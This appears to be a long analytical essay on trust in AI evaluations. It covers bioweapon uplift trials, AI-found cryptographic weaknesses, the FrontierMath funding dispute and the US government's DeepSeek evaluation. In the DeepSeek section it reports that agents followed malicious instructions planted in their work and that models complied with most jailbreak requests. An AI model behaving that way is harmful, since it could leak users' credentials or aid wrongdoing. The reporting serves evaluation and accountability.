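Developers often start with knowledge tests, sets of questions about biology and laboratory problems. These tests cost little to run, and a developer can repeat them on every new model. A high score shows that the model can provide information an attacker might need, but not that an attacker could use it. Uplift trials test for this by giving people the model and measuring what they achieve.

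In Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants averaged 63 percent with the model and 25 percent with only the internet. The uplift, which is the ratio of those averages, was just under the company's lower threshold of 2.8. The ratio is sensitive to the internet-only group's average. If that group had averaged 22 percent, the uplift would have been almost 2.9, above the lower threshold. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would be enough to cause that change.

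However capable the model was, the trial could not have reached the upper threshold, an uplift of five, which Anthropic associated with significant risk. The internet-only group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced an uplift of only four. This limit makes a score just below 2.8 less reassuring than it looks, and it supports the company's decision to add safeguards anyway.

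Saying that a company "cannot rule out" danger is a weaker claim than saying that its model is dangerous. It requires safety to be proven, so uncertainty leads to more precautions. It is also hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that the model could not help someone cause harm, which the company had failed to show.

Anthropic published the averages, the time limit and the thresholds, but not the plans, the full rubric or the detailed modelling behind the thresholds. Publishing the plans would have been reckless, and readers could have learned from the rubric what a good plan contains. The case for withholding the modelling is weaker. Readers need at least an outline of it to judge why the threshold was 2.8 rather than 2 or 4, and an outline need not describe any weapon.

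Evaluations of later models also examined whether AI could help experts. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described a trial in which experts scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors with that model than with earlier ones, though their protocols still contained mistakes that would have caused the protocols to fail. Readers have to trust the company about what counted as a critical error, because explaining the errors would show people how to avoid them.

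### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can do the laboratory work, which a written plan cannot show. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work either with AI models or with the internet only, on tasks that together stood in for a virology procedure. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core of the procedure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

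The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or helped them a great deal.

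A second trial, published at about the same time, found a large effect on problems that people solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.9. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

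The results can differ because the trials measured different things. A model can supply most of a good written answer, and a grader gives credit for each part of it. In a laboratory, a person also needs manual skill and has to notice when something has gone wrong.

Laboratory trials are also more likely to miss an effect, because few novices finish. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each one without AI and 60 percent with it. The chances of completing all five are

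0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent and 0.6⁵ ≈ 8 percent

The model has made success two and a half times as likely. But with about 76 people in each group, as in the laboratory trial, the researchers should expect two successes without AI and six with it. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so failing to find an uplift doesn't show there was none.

The laboratory trial is still the better evidence about what novices could do in mid-2025, because it tested the step that the written trials assume. It suggests that a threshold based on written plans may overstate the danger from novices. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger. Any trial that takes months to run and publish will describe models that developers have since replaced.

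Hong and colleagues could publish their design and results because they used harmless stand-in tasks. Such tasks reduce the need for secrecy, but readers then have to judge how well the tasks represent the real threat.

### What a test report should contain

Most of what readers need to know about a test is not hazardous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. A report should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, how the model scored, how people scored on the same material, and how the results affected the company's conclusions. The standard includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report contains enough detail for anyone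 to vouch for the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Each report gave some useful details that the others left out. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact conditions under which the company had run the model.

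Security can explain only one of these gaps, the missing test questions. A real question from a bioweapons test might be hazardous, and developers also keep questions private so that models cannot train on them, but a company could still publish a harmless question of the same type and difficulty. An attacker would hardly benefit from knowing the running conditions, such as how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were off. Without them, a low score means little, because it may only reflect a lack of effort to make the model do well.

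Hazardous material can be reviewed confidentially instead of published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. The public can then learn that a competent reviewer has seen the evidence, provided the reviewer is free to say what they thought of it.

The standard's first version concentrates on benchmarks, so it does not directly cover uplift trials like Anthropic's, which strongly influenced the decision on Claude Opus 4. It also grades the report rather than the test, so a company could do well by thoroughly documenting a poor test.

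### Two cryptography announcements in one week

Biological tests yield uncertain evidence even for people who can see all of it, but a weakness in cryptography is a mathematical fact that experts can check conclusively if they have the details. Between November 30 and December 5, 2026, Anthropic published one set of cryptographic findings in full and then joined OpenAI in announcing others whose details both companies withheld.

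Rumours had circulated for two weeks that AI had broken RSA, one of the main methods of protecting internet traffic. The four papers Anthropic published on November 30 were instead about the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper described how a future quantum computer might attack two of these standards. The other three supported the security of the same kind of mathematics.

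Anthropic had first shown the results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and companies that advises on how to disclose a break. The panel called the attack "galactic", meaning that it has a theoretical advantage but requires far too much computation to carry out. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Anthropic also published proofs that a computer can check.

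Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but gave almost no details. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It was unclear at first whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers.

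The companies explained more on December 5 in the joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the papers of November 30. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

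| | Papers of November 30 | Findings announced on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms affected | Named | Not named |
| Method | Published, with proofs | Withheld |
| Seriousness | Far too costly to carry out | "Not an immediate threat", with no figures |
| Who could check | A panel beforehand, then anyone | Government agencies and people they briefed |

The statement also omits exactly when the companies made the discoveries and whether both found the same weakness. If two teams independently reached the same result, that would be strong evidence that it is right. But "separately found weaknesses" could also mean two unrelated findings that nobody has replicated.

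The largest gap concerns severity. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries merely weaken the affected methods or break them completely. He nevertheless reads the statement as a sign that AI is not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. The statement doesn't establish this, because a complete break known only to two companies and a few governments might also pose no immediate threat to the public.

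### What people inferred from the silence

People drew conclusions despite the missing details. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several common methods and suggested that a larger version of RSA might serve as a stopgap. It did not say that any of these methods had been weakened, and none had been approved for the networks in question anyway. But the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the advisory that the usual form of elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used method, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be acceptable for now.

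Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had attended a confidential briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes both men, whose advice on RSA differs. Readers could not tell whose advice was right, because the other man was interpreting a public document and Prince could not say what he had been told.

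Published information can reveal what was withheld, as it could with the blank cells in the Census Bureau's older tables. Any advice on how to protect a system also suggests what is wrong with it, so the companies and agencies may have given attackers a useful hint while leaving ordinary users confused.

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the statements of December 5 as a coordinated attempt to calm people after mixed messages had left even experts unsure how serious the threat was. An unnamed US official assured the public that they did not need to hoard food. Secrecy was not the only cause of the panic, since some of it was about the published papers or rumours. But outside cryptographers could explain within a day why the published attack was harmless,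 while nobody could offer a similar explanation for the secret findings.

### Confirmation by people who had seen the evidence

On December 3, before the companies' statement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery existed. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from Anthropic's papers. He said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid," but would not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

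The public received this confirmation instead of evidence. It deserves considerable trust, because the NCSC has expert staff, does not sell AI models and would damage its reputation by endorsing a false claim. The confirmation was also restrained. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and the agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. If the agency had simply wanted to amplify the alarm, it would probably have brought that date forward.

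The confirmation has weaknesses too. The NSA, the NCSC and Cloudflare may all have relied on the same disclosures, so their endorsements may not be independent. Martin's account of the briefing does not explain how the NCSC validated the discovery, and when asked who had made it, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA. The NCSC also had its own message to promote. It had long wanted organisations to take its deadlines seriously, and Whitehouse used the occasion to insist that they "aren't optional".

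The value of an endorsement depends on whether the endorser could have refused it. CIRG was free to make Anthropic's published result look less alarming, and did so. Eurostat could refuse to endorse Greece's accounts. The NCSC could have declined to comment, but would have found it awkward to tell journalists that a warning from its closest intelligence partner was exaggerated. Its word is therefore stronger evidence that the discovery is real than that the official description of its seriousness is right.

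Cryptographers can also check some claims by running the attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described earlier AI-assisted attacks, including one that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a member of CIRG, explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is very easy to verify. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to confirm. Computer-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

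A company with a practical attack could go further and prove that it works without revealing the method. Outsiders would generate test keys, and the company would return the secrets. But the demonstration would identify the vulnerable algorithm, which is one of the facts the companies are hiding, and it would be impossible for a weakness that is not yet practical to exploit. No comparable demonstration exists for bioweapons, because conclusively proving that a model can help someone build one would require building the weapon.

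The people who bear the cost of the warning have the least access to the evidence. Contractors have to replace equipment sooner than planned, and holders of cryptocurrency lost money. Many contractors may comply because the NSA is their customer or regulator, so their compliance shows obedience more than acceptance. A better sign of legitimacy would be organisations following the advice when they are free to ignore it. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed a faster switch, although two of them were OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least Cloudflare had seen more than the public had.

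### Whether danger claims are marketing

AI companies have an incentive to report high danger scores, because these are also high capability scores. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is good. Most statistics offices have no such incentive, since a government seldom gains from a larger deficit figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) says they were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that the risks were acceptable. OpenAI had just said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful features at first.

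Critics had made the charge earlier that year, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to about 40 selected companies because it could find and exploit software flaws. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Too Dangerous* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety warnings as a marketing strategy. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least on a simplified version of the task. He thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation, but not the immediate threat that people had been led to expect.

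The usual reply is that withholding a model costs money. *against credulous ai hype* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who estimated that a general release of Mythos could have raised Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the post, he gave no source for this estimate and ignored the possibility that the model was not ready and the announcement built excitement before the share sale. A release could be delayed because the model is dangerous or because it is not ready, so the delay by itself is weak evidence for either explanation.

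In the cryptography case, the charge of marketing came too early. On December 1, Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused employees of OpenAI and Anthropic of publishing vague, ominous statements they knew would do harm. He complained that security staff had to abandon other work to investigate. He was right that the published papers posed no practical threat, as Anthropic had said, and that hinting at results before releasing them wasted effort. But the NSA issued its warning the next day, and the British confirmation came the day after that. Neither agency stood to gain from the companies' share sales, so marketing cannot fully explain the second set of findings.

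The companies' own actions are also some evidence that the weakness is real. They are moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The work is expensive and customers will barely notice it, so the companies would be unlikely to do it for a weakness they had invented. However, they also argue in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That argument serves their interests, because some people wanted to restrict AI companies' work on cryptography at the time, and readers can treat it as lobbying even if they believe the discovery.

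Time may not settle the dispute either. If organisations replace the weak methods before anyone exploits them, nothing will happen, and sceptics can say there was never much danger. People still argue this way about the year 2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years fixing. Publishing the details would be better evidence, and it will do far less harm once the vulnerable systems are gone, much as the Census Bureau can open individual records after 72 years. Delayed publication is hardly an option for bioweapons, because a dangerous method stays dangerous. The joint statement does not commit the companies to releasing the cryptographic findings and gives no date for doing so.

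## Who pays for and who runs the test

Evaluators keep even some harmless test questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI did not publish most of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark it launched in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the questions and answers, although many people assumed that no AI company could see the questions.

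FrontierMath measures ability, but organisations that test for danger face the same conflict of interest whenever they depend on someone who would gain from a particular result.

### OpenAI's score on a test it had paid for

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25 percent of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out the line and reported that many contributors had not known of the company's role. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" on January 21.

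Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

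Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch acknowledged in its statement that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told only some of them. The contract therefore explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name, but not why many did not know an AI company was involved.

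Some people also doubted the score. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25 percent was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that for many people the jump from 2 to 25 percent "was literally unbelievable".

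Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could have used the problems to guide its research. A company that has the questions and answers can score many experimental versions of a model and keep whichever does best. If ten versions are equally able and chance typically moves each one's score by four points, the best will score about six points above its true ability on average, even though none of them trained on the problems. Several people who replied to the post were more worried that a private supply of very hard problems would help OpenAI build powerful models sooner. They thought some contributors had probably taken part to warn the world about such models.

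Most of the anger was still about disclosure. One commenter objected to the concealment but did not mind that Epoch had taken OpenAI's money or that OpenAI had the solutions. No later test of o3 could resolve this complaint, because contributors had already lost the chance to refuse to contribute.

### What the held-out problems showed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started, and to disclose both publicly. It has since made a public disclosure at least once. Epoch's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states near the top that Google commissioned the work and that Epoch kept editorial control.

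Its other remedy was a held-out set of problems whose solutions the developer never receives. Epoch's early messages about this set were confusing. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3 on April 18, 2025. The model solved about 10 percent of the problems. Dataconomy gives several reasons why this does not disprove OpenAI's December figure of 25 percent. OpenAI had said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let a model do far more work on each problem. Its December results also included a lower figure close to Epoch's, and the released model was a different version, tuned for everyday use. The 25 percent figure may well have been accurate for o3 with those compute settings, but it was a poor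 guide to the product that customers received.

Epoch compared later OpenAI models' scores on the two kinds of problem. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate problems to early research, and Tier 4 is research-level.

| Model and tier | Problems OpenAI had solutions to | Held-out problems |
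|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column. On Tier 4 they did worse. GPT-5.4 Pro did do ten points better on the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the held-out set is too small for that to mean much. With an overall success rate of about half, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

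1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The test could have exposed wholesale memorisation, but a modest advantage could have escaped it.

OpenAI also had the questions, though not the solutions, for the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so it could in principle have solved them itself. Tier 4 is a stricter test because OpenAI received neither. But Epoch still has to send the questions to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models, and relies on the company not to collect them. None of these results shows what happened with o3, but they make it less likely that OpenAI routinely trained on the answers.

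### Wrong answers and a saturated test

During the dispute over who could see the answers, many of them were wrong. Epoch AI later recalled that it had originally estimated errors in 7 percent of the problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The June update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the benchmark.

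*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch then used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to screen the problems before mathematicians checked them. OpenAI's access therefore benefited everyone who used the scores, but it also meant that the company with the most to gain from a high score was the only developer able to compare its models' answers with the official ones and dispute them. Wider access under a duty of confidentiality might have exposed the errors sooner.

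By September 2026 the hardest tier, Tier 4, was of little use for ranking the best models. The best score had been about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98 percent (97.6 percent before rounding, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private). Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and henry reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

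Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2 percent even though only OpenAI had access to the problems, so a developer evidently did not need to own the test to do very well on it. This is reassuring about the recent scores, but it does not help the mathematicians who would have declined to take part.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, openly ran the best-known government comparison of American and Chinese models. It published this evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

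| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick for evading safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
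| Skill | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less for similar performance |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had asked CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party line. The government had therefore chosen the target and one of the main questions before the testing began. The Commerce Department, which published the results, also promotes American technology abroad.

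Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the result a political attack on open science. He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat. He was right that weak safeguards are not evidence of hostile intent. But the hijacking result matters whatever DeepSeek's motives were, because a hijacked agent can still send a company's passwords to a thief.

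The jailbreaking result is harder to interpret. The gap between 94 and 8 percent is far too wide to be a quirk of scoring. But anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so strong refusals would have given little protection against a determined criminal. The finding is more useful to a business choosing a model for its customers. The cost figure depends on which US model CAISI picked. A ratio such as "12 times" could describe a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96, so readers need the underlying rates to know how worried to be.

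This dispute was mainly about motive. A critic could accept every figure and still think that CAISI had asked only the questions on which DeepSeek would look bad. CAISI is not a statistical agency, so the federal rule that tells departments to keep politics out of such agencies does not cover it. Outsiders can download the same DeepSeek models and test them, an advantage that Epoch lacked with o3. It is harder for them to repeat the American half of the comparison, because most of the American models run only on their developers' servers and change over time.

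### Benchmarks as a source of power

Two papers from 2026 treat such disputes as part of a wider problem. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that benchmarks determine which systems people regard as good, and so direct money, prestige and research towards the winners, who are increasingly the laboratories that can afford to compete. They say this harms smaller laboratories and marginalised groups of researchers and users, and they describe the harm using four forms of oppression identified by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group treats its own outlook as universal. One of their examples is a review of 20 question-answering benchmarks, mostly made by elite Western institutions. Several of the benchmarks contained a disproportionate number of questions about men and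 Western places.

On this view the system can be unjust without anyone cheating, because each laboratory's decision to chase the leading benchmarks is reasonable on its own. FrontierMath fits this view poorly because the secrecy was deliberate. Branford and Kraft say the deal between OpenAI and Epoch "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes too far. The deal gave people good reason to doubt one company's score, but Epoch could still measure other companies' models, and its April result corrected the impression OpenAI had created. Their other case, Meta's Llama 4 models, is stronger. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. Disclosing who had paid for the tests would not have helped there, because the scores themselves were flawed.

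Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain the same concentration of power through economics. They write a model's benchmark score s as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, for instance from training on the answers, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, which they treat as something that wears out. A question separates strong models from weak ones only if its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. As models improve, more questions become too easy and B falls. If B halves, the variance of the random part of the score quadruples.

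Replacing worn-out questions means hiring people who work at the limits of their field, and Esposito and Zhang assume that each step in difficulty costs more than the last. A private producer receives only part of the benefit of a good test to society, so it spends too little. A wealthy developer that wants a hard test can then pay for one and set the terms. Esposito and Zhang propose public funding, independent governance and open procedures, with the current questions kept secret. Their evidence on the price of expertise comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers and so benefits if clients believe expert judgment is scarce. FrontierMath's history still supports them, since its hardest tier lasted 14 months.

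Their equation also shows why money cannot remove a conflict of interest. OpenAI's funding paid for harder questions, which raised B for everyone, but its exclusive access could have raised ξ only for its own models. Spending more on questions would not remove any such increase.

### Testers and policy camps

A tester that takes no money from developers can still look partisan. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want the law to require evaluations. Opponents can say that these groups are lobbying for their allies' income. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

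Epoch AI shows how hard it is to avoid both criticisms. Its donor list includes a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports AI safety and policy groups. Readers can object to that grant if they distrust safety advocates, or to Epoch's work on FrontierMath if they distrust OpenAI. Publishing the amounts at least lets them decide how much either matters.

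Leicht also describes a "rabbit-duck problem", in which people draw opposite conclusions from the same result. When testers coax a model into misbehaving, worried readers think the model is dangerous, while sceptics say the testers provoked the misbehaviour. He suggests that evaluators measure how often models misbehave in realistic conditions and end with a clear recommendation on release. He argues that otherwise each alarming report that changes nothing makes the next one easier to ignore.

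Leicht's main remedy is to separate testing from advocacy. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses, hired by government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry. This would weaken the charge that evaluators are campaigning for their own income. It would also make them depend on pleasing clients, which is safe only if the client has no preferred result. OpenAI, a client for FrontierMath, had an obvious interest in the results, and the DeepSeek evaluation shows that a government can have such an interest too. Leicht offers no direct evidence that political ties have reduced the public's acceptance of evaluations, so his argument is best read as a forecast of how opponents will attack evaluations.

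### Whether hard tests need insiders

Epoch defended its original deal by saying that hard benchmarks require substantial resources and that it had approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. On this argument, tests made without developers' money will have to be easier.

A foundation or government could easily have paid for FrontierMath, though the cost would have been a heavy burden for a small organisation at the time. One estimate in the LessWrong discussion, inferred from Epoch's job advertisements, was between $400,000 and $2 million. The upper figure is about half of what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch for general support in April 2024.

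Later tests have avoided this arrangement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduces Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences supported it. Nobody has the solutions, so no developer can obtain them in advance. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed answers, but promises the same access to every buyer.

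Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark whose problems and code are entirely public. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and a computer checks each proof. Every model gets one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Models will eventually learn published solutions in training, so Epoch plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training ended.

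First Proof (2026) used human judges instead. In October, 30 experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade answers to ten research problems without knowing which system had written each answer. The best system solved nine. The organisers published the problems, solutions, referee reports and costs. Running that system on all ten problems cost $1,888, and running GPT-6 Astra directly cost $36.

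These tests show that someone other than a developer can pay for a hard mathematics benchmark, but mathematics is an unusually easy field in which to do this. It has many unsolved problems, and publishing them endangers nobody. A test of bioweapons knowledge needs questions that evaluators cannot safely publish, and METR could study the pace of research at Anthropic only with access that the company granted. Even in mathematics, Epoch relied on OpenAI for early access to Astra. Outside funding can remove a developer's control over the questions, but developers still decide who may test a model before its release.

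## What experiments and surveys show about public trust in numbers

In most disputes over official figures and AI scores, several things changed at once. Within about three years, for example, the Census Bureau chose a new method, admitted that its figures contained errors and consulted people badly. danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued that openness about error had weakened trust, but it is impossible to tell from the dispute alone which of these changes was responsible. An experiment can isolate the effect of openness by showing randomly chosen groups the same number with or without its uncertainty. Such experiments suggest that openness reduces trust only slightly, at least when the number is ordinary and the reader has nothing to lose.

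### Ranges and words

The best-known experiments are in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text on British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Every text gave a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only this figure, a second also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

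The team ran four such experiments, with 4,249 people in total, and pooled the results as effect sizes:

d = (average trust with uncertainty stated − average trust without it) / standard deviation

| How the text stated uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| In words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If people's answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.15 means a typical person who saw the range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the group that saw no uncertainty. The verbal statement, which was vaguer than the range, lowered trust much more, putting a typical person at the 29th percentile of the same group.

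Small differences in format also affected trust. In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, "range between 17,000 and 215,000". This did not significantly reduce trust, even though the top of the range is more than 12 times the bottom, making it proportionally wider than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Writing the same range as "±99,000" did reduce trust. Calling the figure "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not make readers think the number was less certain.

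In the last test, on October 15, 2019, the live BBC News website randomly showed readers one of three versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Some versions gave the rate only as 3.9 percent, while others called it an estimate or added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as other readers did. This test is better evidence than one that uses a made-up article, although the people who answered already trusted the statisticians, and the survey recorded only their immediate reaction.

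These results are less reassuring if readers do not take in how wide a range is. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, and people's sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. An evaluator could therefore publish a very wide interval and keep readers' trust partly because they did not understand it.

### Replications and contrary findings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the test early in the Covid-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the verbal warning significantly reduced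 trust in the people who had produced the number.

A second study asked 2,309 people in Britain about current or predicted Covid deaths. Giving a range had no significant effect on trust in either case. It also didn't make people think the number was less certain, even when the forecast ran from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day. This again suggests that many readers don't take in the range.

Some studies, however, have found that showing uncertainty reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a forecast of Covid deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* describes a Norwegian trial on wearing glasses as protection against Covid, in which a margin of error combined with a plain-language statement made the information seem less trustworthy.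 The effect in a parallel American trial was smaller and not significant.

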